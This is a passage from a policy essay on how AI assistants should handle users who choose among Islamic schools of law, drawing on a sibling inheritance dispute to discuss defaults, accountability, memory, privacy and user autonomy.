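When an assistant with millions of users assumes a school for every user who doesn't name one, its developer does something close to legislating. Anthropic describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices". The legislators who chose among the schools, however, had to publish statutes that opponents could attack and later legislatures could amend. Kolt and colleagues complain that key decisions about company-written rules for AI often lack enough public input or scrutiny.

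A developer could leave general choices, such as which views count as recognised, to a body that people can hold to account. Bao and colleagues likewise want accountable governance to handle unresolved conflicts. In *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018, since revised), Boer and Sileno argue that the design of a large AI system already distributes powers, duties and opportunities to contest decisions, as an institution does. A user who thinks an assistant misstates Maliki law should therefore have somewhere to complain.

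But no body has authority over all Muslims, let alone over everyone who uses a chatbot. A state's fatwa office serves one country, and scholars have long distrusted reforms that ruling elites imposed. The assistant also needs a default in the meantime. A developer can at least publish its defaults, as Ansari's developers publish their instructions, and let scholars from each school correct what the assistant says about their school's law.

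Neither the developer nor the assistant should settle the siblings' dispute. If they cannot agree, the assistant can refer them to a court or to an arbitrator they both accept. State law may decide who owns the car regardless of how the schools rule. Kolt and colleagues treat the law as a minimum standard for AI systems, so the assistant should not help the son evade it.

### Where the comparison fails

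The religious rules worked partly because consulting a second jurist took effort. Asking an AI assistant again takes almost none, and a user can always try another company's assistant. A rule that only one assistant follows will hardly slow down a user determined to find the answer he wants, though it may help one who has not realised that he is being inconsistent.

The assistant may also have no record of the first question. OpenAI's 2025 document explains that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system cuts part of it, and the user may not know which part. If the son asks about the gold in a new conversation with no memory of the old one, the assistant cannot know about the car. His question about Shafi'i law will look harmless, as it would from almost anyone else. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message. Anthropic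 thinks this exercise can help when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, but it cannot help much if Claude sees only one piece.

Better memory would threaten privacy. To check a person's consistency over the years, an assistant would need a record of his religious questions, his school of law, his marriages and his family quarrels. A mufti might remember what a neighbour asked him last year, but a company would have searchable records on millions of people, which a government or a hostile relative might want to see. Catching people who mix different schools' rules on ritual washing cannot justify keeping such records. The assistant could instead check consistency within a single document, such as the statement of the estate, and keep nothing afterwards. It would then miss some abuses, but that seems better than keeping the records.

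Nobody can easily check a user's affiliation either. Neighbours often knew which school a family followed, but a chatbot user can just type that he is a Maliki. Most people who say so are presumably telling the truth, so an assistant should normally believe them, even though it will then believe the son too.

Many users belong to no school. Al-Qarafi gave such people the answer he found best supported, but a developer who does the same chooses for a whole population. The problem is harder outside religious law, where a label such as "progressive" or "traditional" does not come with a founder, a set of law books or a list of conditions. If a user borrows a progressive view on one question, no agreed text shows which other commitments should come with it. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can flatten the people they describe. Users also change their minds, and a man who refused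 meat in March but orders a steak in June may have heard a good argument in between. Wu and Bodhwani note that it takes repeated observations to separate a lasting preference from a passing one.

Finally, a chatbot has no recognised standing. It has nothing like a Mamluk jurist's licence, and no judge has to honour its answer. This is a good reason not to let it decide between the siblings, but it can still calculate their shares and name the schools it used. It is harder to defend a chatbot asking users for their reasons, because a person who would explain himself to a rabbi may reasonably resent the same question from software.

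### May adults choose norms for any reason?

Some people would reject most of these rules on principle. They would argue that an adult may leave a religion, join another school or borrow a single rule because it is convenient, without having to justify this to a company's product. In their view, an assistant that asks a man why he has changed schools is policing his religion. They could cite the Hanafi jurist Ibn al-Humam, who saw no objection to a layperson's taking the lighter ruling, and OpenAI's 2025 document, which sets a goal of maximising users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible.

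This view seems right for worship, diet and dress. Al-Shatibi believed that the law should free people from their desires. A believer may find that persuasive, but an assistant should not enforce it. A user who wants to keep to one school can ask the assistant to remind him when he departs from it.

The argument is much weaker for the estate, because the son's choice also governs what his sister receives. He is preparing the accounts, and she may never learn that the rule changed between the car and the gold. If both heirs had the same information, a defender of free choice could fairly reply that she is an adult too and can ask her own assistant to make the case for Hanafi law. If she does know and still accepts $10,000, the assistant has no reason to object, because she is free to give up part of her share.
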